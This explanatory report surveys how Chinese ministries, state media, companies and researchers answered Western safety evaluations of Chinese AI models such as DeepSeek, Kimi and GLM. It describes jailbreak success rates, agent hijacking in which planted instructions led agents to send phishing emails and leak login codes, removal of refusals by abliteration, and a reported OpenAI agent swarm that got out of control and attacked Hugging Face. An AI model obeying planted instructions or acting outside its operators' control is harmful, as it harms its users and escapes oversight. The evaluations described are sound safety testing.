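# How Chinese officials, companies and researchers have answered Western criticism of Chinese AI models' safety

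## What did Western assessments say about the safety of Chinese models?

Several Chinese companies publish open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI, the GLM models) and Alibaba (the Qwen models). Since early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese AI a political subject in the West, governments, institutes and security firms there have tested these models and published mostly critical results. Chinese ministries, state media, companies and safety researchers have variously called the findings political, disputed the methods, pointed to China's own testing rules, published new evidence, changed a model or said nothing.

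Western critics have raised four different questions about Chinese models: whether a model refuses harmful requests, whether an AI agent running on it resists hijacking, whether it censors political subjects, and whether the company behind it has sound safety practices. Each reply has to be judged against the criticism it addresses. The same documents often include two other complaints, that Chinese apps send user data to China and that Chinese developers copied American models, but these have little to do with how a model behaves.

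Most of the numbers come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models as part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), some of them public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of them. Ticong (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of querying DeepSeek's online service. The results therefore describe the model without any filter that DeepSeek might add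 in its app.

The evaluation had an openly political setting. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to look for "malign foreign influence" in them, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. This setting made the evaluation easy for Chinese officials to criticize, but it has no bearing on whether the measurements were right.

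### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for a phishing email, and many add filters to block what the training misses. These measures are the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find such failures, and testers usually measure the share of harmful requests that get through.

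Private firms red-teamed DeepSeek R1 within weeks of its release. Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on 50 prompts sampled from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours, and measured the percentage for which it found a working jailbreak. Cisco compared R1 with models including ones from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Promptfoo, a Silicon Valley security firm, also found DeepSeek open to jailbreaks. In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, drew on evidence including Cisco's test and advised DeepSeek to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before the next release. These tests were small and DeepSeek has since replaced the model, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

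CAISI's result was starker and is the most cited. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. The 94% figure does not measure how often DeepSeek would comply with such requests without jailbreaking.

Nine months later, the findings were less uniform. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described it as probably the most capable open-weight model at that time, with cyber skills close to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI's verdict on its safeguards and security was "mixed", so readers can quote different parts of the assessment to support different conclusions.

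CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 single requests for help with offensive hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, both when CAISI asked directly and when it used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That jailbreak also tended to make the answers the model did give less detailed.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI gave it as an agent. In these tasks, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber offence when nobody states a malicious purpose. The model blocks requests that state such a purpose much more reliably than it blocks the work itself, and an attacker can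 leave the purpose out. Defenders also write exploits, however, and CAISI acknowledged that many cyber tasks have both offensive and defensive uses. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported the same gap in the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded compliance and detail but did not check accuracy, so we can't infer that the answers would have helped anyone make anything.

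CAISI tested the American models with the filters that their developers switch on for the public, but tested GLM-5.2 with no extra filter, because that is how it would run on a user's own server. This difference makes the scores harder to compare. CAISI also warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results. Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, a procedure known as abliteration. CAISI therefore called its results a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because they measure misuse by prompting alone. Good scores for GLM-5.2 are little evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker who can modify the model on their own server.

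Progress at one Chinese company does not carry over to the others. CAISI mainly evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and found the Chinese frontier roughly eight months behind the American one. FAR.AI researchers tested the model's safeguards in *Security Stress Test* and found that a jailbreak for the previous model, V3.2, which was circulating on social media, worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

### Resisting agent hijacking

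Agent hijacking differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker. An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as an email account or a file store, which requires reading material that strangers wrote. An attacker plants instructions in that material, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task.

CAISI's technical post *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* says current agents are vulnerable because they combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data in one input without clearly separating them. To test an agent, evaluators give it a legitimate user task and hide a malicious "injection task" in the data it will encounter. They count the hijacking as successful if the agent completes the injection task. One of CAISI's injection tasks tells the agent to email everyone the user has a meeting with and include a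 link that supposedly leads to meeting notes.

In the September 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions of this kind. In a simulation, they sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login credentials. Ticong cites the full report as finding that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

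American models can also be hijacked, as CAISI showed before it reported on DeepSeek. In the work behind its technical post, red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI wrote new attacks for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Over five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% when testers tried each attack once to 80% when they tried it 25 times. A hijacking rate therefore depends on the attacks and the number of attempts as well as the model. The "twelve times" figure is strong evidence about the attacks CAISI used in 2025, but it isn't a fixed property of DeepSeek, still less of Chinese models generally.

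For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI took 31 public hijacking attacks and picked the best one for each combination of four attacker tasks and three hiding places (emails, calendar events and documents). None of the selected attacks hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps searching for attacks tailored to the model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, though this second test covered only one attacker task and one hiding place. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably more robust" than other open-weight models. Even with that caution, the claim that Chinese models are easy to hijack no longer applied to all of them by late 2026.

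### Political censorship

Some assessments tested what models say about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has an official line. In January 2025, Promptfoo asked DeepSeek 1,156 politically sensitive questions and concluded that it kept to the Party's restrictions. For its 2025 evaluation, CAISI used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. CAISI checked the answers for CCP narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American models did.

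Misleading CCP talking points appeared in a modest share of answers. In the figures Ticong reports for one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 matched them in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. These figures support the fourfold gap, but most of it appears when people ask in Chinese.

The effect of language was clearer still in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. CAISI gave each model a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the Party's talking points that the model agrees with when it answers a test question. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was close to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had enlarged its question set since the DeepSeek report and warned that scores from the two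 reports are not comparable, so the 26% should not be compared with the 12% reported for DeepSeek.

That evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption. It included no jailbreak or hijacking results, so it can't be used to judge the model's safety in those respects.

Censorship also differs from the other faults because Chinese rules call for it. The Washington Times noted that a 2023 government directive told developers to keep their models to "core socialist values". No Chinese authority wants DeepSeek's agents to leak login codes, but a company that changed its model's political answers to satisfy CAISI would probably have trouble with the Chinese authorities. We should therefore expect Chinese replies about censorship to differ from replies about jailbreaks, which both governments have some interest in fixing.

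One study suggests that the two kinds of fault may be connected. On 20 November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek models were prone to write flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing finds sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, took this as a sign that Chinese models act on the Party line as well as repeating it (FDD 2025). CrowdStrike's finding does not establish that, because the worse code could be an unintended side effect of political training, though it would still be a defect for anyone who runs it.

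### Company practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades companies on their safety practices, including their plans for future models. The institute gathers public evidence and surveys each company, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The final score is an average on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The summer edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), was the first to include DeepSeek. The winter edition, also titled *AI Safety Index* (2025), added Alibaba Cloud, and the latest, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026. None of these editions includes Moonshot.

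| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI (US) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Anthropic (US, highest score) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |

DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F in a year, so a grade means little without its edition. The three companies that failed in Summer 2026 came from three different countries (xAI from the US, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France), and the Future of Life Institute itself wrote that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". The panel for the two most recent editions was also not purely Western, since it included Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

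The Chinese firms' grades also varied by domain. For current harms, which includes benchmark tests of how models behave, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- in Summer 2026, while Meta, which finished above both overall, received a D-. The Chinese firms lost marks overall mostly because they lacked published documents and plans. All three got an F for risk assessment and another for existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling very powerful systems. None had published a full safety framework. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked Z.ai to publish the one it promised at the Seoul AI summit.

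In the first of these editions, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged a weakness in its comparison. It noted that it grades companies on self-governance and disclosure, norms that are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI, which leaves companies less to promise voluntarily. In the winter edition, the institute reported that reviewers had commended Chinese firms for practices their government requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. By Summer 2026 it was more critical. It said that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than any safety leadership of their own, and it described deferring entirely to government guidance on existential safety as "complete passivity". The praise and the criticism can both be right, because a firm may follow demanding rules on content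 and still say nothing about a model that its developers can't control if the rules don't require it to.

### Data and distillation

The executive summary of *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, combines at least three separate accusations, each of which needs its own evidence. It says that DeepSeek's app siphons user data to China, creates security vulnerabilities and relies on a model that covertly censors information. It also says that DeepSeek appears to have built the model with stolen American technology.

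The criticism about data applies to DeepSeek's app and online service. Text typed into the app goes to the company, and it is reasonable to ask where the company stores it and who can demand it. Someone who runs the downloaded weights on their own computer does not have to send DeepSeek anything. Hartford made this point in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, after CAISI's evaluation set off claims that the weights themselves were spying on users. He objected that CAISI had presented no evidence of backdoors, surveillance mechanisms or malicious code in them. He is right about that, since CAISI's published findings concern hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. But self-hosting only addresses the data problem. The model remains just as easy to hijack, and its new operator loses whatever filters the company ran.

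Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The complaint that Chinese developers did this with American models without permission is a dispute about property and terms of use, and its outcome would not change the 94% figure. DeepSeek has addressed part of the complaint in a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The company said that it had trained its V3 base model only on plain web pages and e-books, without adding any synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but said that it had not intentionally included such data during the "cooldown" phase of pre-training. It left open how much the model learned from those answers by accident.

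### Who speaks for China

No single body answers for Chinese AI, and a statement from one of the following does not commit the rest.

- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs takes questions at regular press briefings, and the Chinese embassy in Washington sends comments to American reporters. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) comes in when a dispute touches trade, export controls or sanctions on companies.
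- State media, such as the news agency Xinhua and the newspaper *Global Times*, publish commentaries that are often blunter than the ministries. They operate under Party control, but a commentary is not a formal government position.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator. It runs the filing system, under which a company must register a generative AI service, with a safety assessment, before offering it to the public. A standards committee known as TC260 writes the tests for that assessment.
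- The companies can reply for themselves in statements, technical papers and survey answers, or by changing a model. Many have also signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry body, the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA).
- Research institutes such as Yi Zeng's in Beijing and the Shanghai AI Laboratory run tests of their own, on Chinese and Western models alike. Their researchers take part in international scientific work on AI risk and don't speak for the ministries.

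## How have Chinese ministries, embassies and state media answered?

Chinese officials have answered American accusations about copied models, military ties and user data, often within a day, but they appear not to have responded to the safety tests. Searches in English and Chinese found no official reply to CAISI's 2025 results on DeepSeek or to its assessment of Kimi K3, and none of the official statements described below mentions a jailbreak, a hijacked agent or the AI Safety Index. Most of the replies concern trade and technological rivalry, so they are little help in judging whether a Chinese model is safe to use.

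### The exchanges in order

The Foreign Ministry settled on its basic wording early in 2025. When a reporter asked about the worldwide attention to DeepSeek on 10 February, spokesperson Guo Jiakun talked about making open-source AI available to developing countries and opposed drawing ideological lines, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025). In March, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had told staff not to open any DeepSeek app or website on government devices. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, and that it would protect its companies' rights, according to udn's *國安疑慮？傳美商務部禁政府設備用DeepSeek 陸外交部回應了*. Nineteen months later, she gave almost the same answer to a much wider ban.

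In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed senior US official who said that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official pointed to more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army and the defence industry, which Reuters could not verify independently. On 26 June Defence Ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang objected to "slander and smear" and said little else in reply, according to *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (Jiang, 2025). He could have given a stronger reply by pointing out that anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so procurement records can show that the army wants to use them but not, on their own, that the company is helping.

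Distillation became the main subject in 2026. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology chief, accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The next day Guo called the claims "entirely baseless" and said they smeared the achievements of China's AI industry. CNA's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* also quotes him urging Washington to stop containing Chinese technology and to cooperate more. DeepSeek had released a new model a few hours before Guo spoke.

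On 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios made the more specific charge that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, using an internal platform that switched quickly between access methods to avoid detection. Asked about the charge the next day, spokesperson Lin Jian credited Chinese progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and objected to politicising technology. Neither *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026) nor Global Times' *Politicizing and weaponizing tech and trade issues only disrupts global AI development* reports Lin commenting on the platform.

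MOFCOM did argue about the facts when it replied that month to American threats of an investigation and sanctions. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and to Chinese successes in fields such as front-end coding, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A short interval does leave less time to copy the newest American model, but MOFCOM gave no dates, and a developer could still have distilled an earlier model. A developer that leads in one skill could also have copied other skills.

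The largest accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The agencies dated the distillation to at least 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：中美都是AI大国 应加强合作*. They advised American developers to alter their models' answers to suspected distillers and to share intelligence with one another. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* adds that the agencies listed the American models each company had allegedly targeted and disputed the low training cost that had made DeepSeek famous.

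Mao said on 9 September that she had not read the reports. She then repeated that China's progress came from self-reliance and asked the US to stop making unfounded accusations, as Global Times reported. She could hardly have judged the agencies' findings without reading them, so she was responding to such accusations in general. Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026) left out her remark that she had not read the reports.

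MOFCOM's statement that day was longer and sharper. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* includes a full translation. The ministry said that the accusation had no basis in fact or law, that developers everywhere use distillation, which it called a neutral technique, and that American companies also distil Chinese models extensively. It accused the US of using its security agencies to serve private firms, and it attacked those firms' user agreements for restricting access by country. MOFCOM ended by offering professional talks between the two governments and promising countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

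Five days later Guo answered a question about an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had called for a global slowdown in AI development and warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He wanted Washington to cooperate with China on the pace of development while still restricting China's access to advanced chips. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Guo saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Guo also called on everyone to promote AI for good, but Global Times' summary of his answer includes no response to the proposed slowdown.

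On 19 October the US Department of Homeland Security made public a late-July order banning DeepSeek from the computer systems of civilian federal agencies. The agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party products developed using DeepSeek, and may not buy new ones. The department is concerned, among other things, that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could gain access to sensitive American data, according to KSAT's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Global Times reports that Mao again accused the US of overstretching national security and politicising technology, and again said that China would protect its companies.

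MOFCOM called the ban discriminatory, demanded that Washington revoke it and promised "all necessary measures" against anything that harmed Chinese interests. According to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems, vows necessary measures*, the ministry also said in the same statement that China keeps AI safe and controllable, that its Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law protect data, and that Chinese AI companies obey local law wherever they operate. It cited no test of DeepSeek or any other model.

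That same day MOFCOM rejected American sanctions on five entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) quotes the ministry accusing Washington of "hyping up" so-called trade secret theft. Ding was convicted in January of stealing AI trade secrets, and the conviction was partly overturned in August. Even so, a bare denial is less convincing against a case that has been tried in court than it was against an anonymous official's claims in June 2025.

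### No reply to the test results

China's National Day holiday explains some of the silence that followed CAISI's DeepSeek report of 30 September 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had posted the transcript of that day's briefing, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 30, 2025* (2025), by 8:25 a.m. Washington time, so the briefing almost certainly took place before CAISI published. In the transcript, the ministry also announced that it would hold no briefings from 1 to 8 October, though reporters could still send questions by fax, email or WeChat. The ministry does use written answers. The same transcript ends with one about Iran's nuclear programme, in response to a question raised after the briefing.

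Briefings resumed on 9 October. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2025* (2025), contains eleven questions, none about CAISI or DeepSeek, and the next day's, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on October 10, 2025* (2025), has nothing on the subject either. The ministry was silent partly because no reporter raised it, although the BBC, AFP, Reuters and Bloomberg all asked questions at one or both briefings.

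Chinese state media could have done so. On 9 October a *Global Times* reporter asked Guo about a hostile American report, but it was about visas and universities. It came from the House Select Committee, which had also written *DeepSeek Unmasked*. Guo said the committee had no credibility and accused American politicians of overstretching national security, so the ministry was willing to attack an American report that day. The holiday explains a delay of about a week, but not the lack of an answer afterwards.

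I think officials haven't answered CAISI's test results because "smear" and "containment" are replies to an accusation of wrongdoing. The useful response to a test result is to run the test again, which spokespeople don't do. Another possible reason, though I think a weaker one, is that officials respond to threats of action such as sanctions, and a test score isn't a threat. That fits MOFCOM's replies in July and October 2026, but Guo also answered a post on X by Kratsios and an essay by a chief executive, neither of which had any legal force. The ministries may also have seen no advantage in drawing attention to CAISI's figures. Their silence doesn't show that they accept the figures.

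Chinese officials acknowledge that AI is risky. MOFCOM's September statement said the industry was going through a period of emerging risks, which China and the US should handle responsibly. The Los Angeles Times noted that the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. But officials discuss the risks of AI in general and do not mention the faults foreign testers have found in particular Chinese models.

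### Testing the arguments

The official replies drew on a few arguments. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) used more of them than the Foreign Ministry did, and only MOFCOM threatened to retaliate.

| Date | Speaker | Charge or measure | Arguments in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Defence Ministry | DeepSeek helps the military | Smear |
| 24 April 2026 | Foreign Ministry | Industrial-scale distillation | No basis; containment; cooperation |
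| 23 July 2026 | Foreign Ministry | Moonshot copied Anthropic's model | Self-reliance; politicisation; cooperation |
| July 2026 | MOFCOM | Distillation, with a threat of sanctions | No evidence; double standards; containment; cooperation; countermeasures |
| 9 September 2026 | Foreign Ministry | Distillation advisory | No basis; self-reliance; cooperation |
| 9 September 2026 | MOFCOM | Distillation advisory | No evidence; double standards; misuse of national security; containment; cooperation; countermeasures |
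| 14 September 2026 | Foreign Ministry | A Chinese lead would be dangerous | Fearmongering; cooperation |
| 20 October 2026 | Foreign Ministry | DeepSeek ban | Overstretched national security; politicisation |
| 20 October 2026 | MOFCOM | DeepSeek ban | Overstretched national security; containment; Chinese law protects data; cooperation; countermeasures |

Global Times complained that the September advisory provided no evidence. The agencies gave details such as the companies, the models and the starting date, but an outsider would need the American developers' records to confirm them, so the complaint is partly reasonable. MOFCOM's counter-claim has the same weakness, because the ministry said that American development reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models but didn't name any of those reports.

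CSET noticed a tension in MOFCOM's July statement, which denies that Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. The September wording avoids some of this tension. It calls the accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation baseless, and a company could distil on a modest scale without contradicting that. The dispute is then about how much distillation took place and by what means, and MOFCOM offered no figures on either.

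None of this rebuts the safety test results. CAISI published success rates for attacks on open-weight models, so anyone who doubts the figures can download the models and test them.

**Double standards.** According to Lianhe Zaobao, the American complaint is that Chinese companies used American models without permission and deliberately got around the restrictions on them. The agencies accept that distillation itself has legitimate uses. MOFCOM stresses that Chinese developers share their models openly with companies around the world, including American ones. But an American company that trains on such a model is using something its developer chose to share, so the two cases are less alike than the ministry suggests.

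MOFCOM's criticism of the user agreements is more relevant, and it is a serious argument about competition. If shutting out customers because of where they live is unfair, then evading the restriction looks less like theft.

**National security.** A government can decide what its employees install, and concern about servers in China is sensible for DeepSeek's app. The October order also covers third-party products developed using DeepSeek, including any that run on American servers. The concern about Chinese servers doesn't apply to those, but the Department of Homeland Security referred to "multiple threat vectors", so it may have had other grounds for including them.

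In its statement, MOFCOM cited China's cybersecurity and privacy laws but didn't address the American department's concern about what Chinese authorities could obtain. The laws might reassure someone who fears that a company will be careless with data.

**Containment.** Beijing's most general argument is that Washington criticises Chinese AI to hold it back. In the Chinese text of the September statement, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), MOFCOM plays on two words for winning, saying that America wants to win alone (独赢), which would keep humanity from winning together (共赢).

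American officials have themselves supplied much of the evidence for the charge that competition motivates their criticism. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI", adding that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI's official tasks include assessing the state of international AI competition. President Trump said in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, and Amodei openly asked for chip restrictions to preserve the American lead.

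CAISI chose the models, the attacks and the scoring, and an institute whose political superiors want American AI to win might make choices that favor American models. That is a good reason to check its work, but it doesn't show that the measurements are wrong. Chinese laboratories could test whether those choices distorted the results without CAISI's permission, using DeepSeek's own weights. CAISI's successful attacks on Claude and its more favorable findings about GLM-5.2 count against the idea that politics dictates its results.

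Politics can still influence which models get tested. The White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models in particular, so the public will hear more about their faults than it otherwise would, even if every number is accurate. More reported faults don't necessarily mean that Chinese models are worse than others that nobody has examined as closely. Chinese spokespeople could fairly make this point, which is narrower than the charge of containment they actually make.

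Most of the replies ask for cooperation. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, asks what cooperation on safety could look like if the US also restricts China's access to the most advanced computing power. Amodei's essay has this problem, because he wants China to help with a slowdown while the US keeps a permanent advantage in chips. The Chinese offers are very general. None proposes that the two countries exchange test results, or that a Chinese developer fix a fault that an American institute has found.

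MOFCOM's threats were conditional. In September it promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies in the name of fighting distillation, and in October it promised a response to anything that substantively harmed China's interests. Washington has some reason to take these threats seriously, since Beijing had proposed export limits on certain advanced AI models the week before the DeepSeek order became public. Such threats can discourage the US from acting on a safety finding, but they aren't evidence that the finding is wrong.

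### What state media add

Xinhua and *China Daily* mostly relayed what the spokespeople had said, sometimes in stronger language. *China Daily* ran Mao's fairly mild remarks of 9 September under the headline *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). *Global Times* also published analysts' comments and its own editorials.

Liu Wei, who directs a human-machine interaction laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, discussed the distillation advisory with Global Times. He said that Washington habitually confuses commercial competition with national security, and that it links Chinese companies to the government and the military to justify further sanctions. In his view, the rapid progress of Chinese models has made the US anxious about its lead. Liu has the expertise to discuss how distillation works or how to detect it, but in the article he repeats the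 ministry's political case.

The newspaper's main editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* also quotes its argument that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. This argument does concern safety, and it is close to Amodei's own view that a global slowdown needs Chinese cooperation. It may well be right, and it is a reason to include China in safety work. But including China would not by itself make existing Chinese models safer, and testers would still have to report what they found in them.

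Analysts discussed the October ban mainly in economic terms. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua as saying the ban would substantially raise the cost of AI for federal agencies and their contractors. Ma also saw the ban as part of a larger American strategy against Chinese open-source models that also includes measures against distillation and developing American open-source competitors. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, said earlier American restrictions had failed to stop Chinese technology and had hurt American innovation.

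Cost is one of the few subjects on which a Chinese analyst and CAISI have made claims that can be compared. In 2025 CAISI found that, across its 13 performance benchmarks, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance, which suggests that Chinese models aren't always cheaper. Both companies' models and prices have since changed, so the finding doesn't refute Ma's forecast about 2026. Even if Ma is right, any saving has to be weighed against the security risk, which he did not discuss.

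Ma observed that anyone can run Chinese open-source models themselves, so Washington can keep them out of federal agencies but can't prevent their wider use. He is probably right. Zhang supports the point with figures from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. Every week since early February 2026, Chinese models have made up more than 30% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) used there by US companies. CAISI had reported a similar trend, with downloads of DeepSeek models up almost 1,000% between January and September 2025. But CAISI presented this growth as a reason for concern, and reasonably so, because a fault in a model does more harm when more people use it.

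State media have also responded by pointing to a safety failure at a US company. In August 2026 the state-run China News Service published a commentary that contrasted the threats against Moonshot with an accident at OpenAI. The commentary, which AFPBB News reproduced as *【三里河中国経済観察】中国AIへの批判は発展を止められない*, said that an OpenAI model had got out of control and taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, the website where developers share open-source models. It said the people dealing with the attack had used Chinese AI tools, which it did not name. The writer found it ironic that the US would try to hold back Chinese AI and then need its help in a crisis.

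The incident was real, and OpenAI's own investigation concluded that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack. This is strong evidence against the idea that American AI is safe because it is American, but it doesn't defend DeepSeek, because a failure at OpenAI in July 2026 doesn't change how often DeepSeek's agents obeyed planted instructions in 2025. The commentary concluded from such dangers that countries should share their technology and experience, which would presumably include taking one another's test results seriously.

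The counter-charge most closely related to safety testing is against Anthropic. Global Times cited a *Financial Times* report that the company had declined to give UK AISI its latest model for testing before release, and that some in the British government feared it was falling in with American protectionism. In the same article, Liu Gang, chief economist at a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, warned that geopolitical tension was fragmenting cooperation on AI while many gaps in safety remained. If the report is accurate, the criticism is legitimate, because comparing Chinese and American models depends on independent access to both. CAISI and UK AISI can test GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek on their own computers without the developer's agreement, but a company can withhold a closed American model.

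## Do the objections to how the tests were run hold up?

Most of the findings about unsafe behaviour hold up against the objections, although some comparisons with American models should be worded more narrowly. The objections to the political scores and the AI Safety Index are stronger, because the evaluators had to choose standards that a Chinese reader could reasonably reject.

The official Chinese statements described above dispute American motives rather than test methods. Much of the technical criticism of CAISI's 2025 DeepSeek report came from Hartford, an independent developer who makes "uncensored" models and so has a stake in the argument. Other objections rest on conditions the evaluators themselves disclosed.

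### Private benchmarks

Hartford objected that CAISI had used "secret benchmarks" that nobody else could reproduce or verify. Outsiders can't repeat those tests exactly, and this affects the safety results more than the capability results. Only one of the nine capability benchmarks in CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment was private. But CAISI kept its malicious cyber requests and biological questions private, along with HijackEval, the simulated workspace in which it tried to hijack agents.

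Evaluators have reason to keep their tests secret. Once a test question is public, it can end up in a model's training data, and a good score may then reflect memory rather than ability. A developer who knows the exact attacks in a security test can also block those and leave the model open to others. CAISI argued in its work on hijacking that evaluators should design new attacks for each model, as real attackers would.

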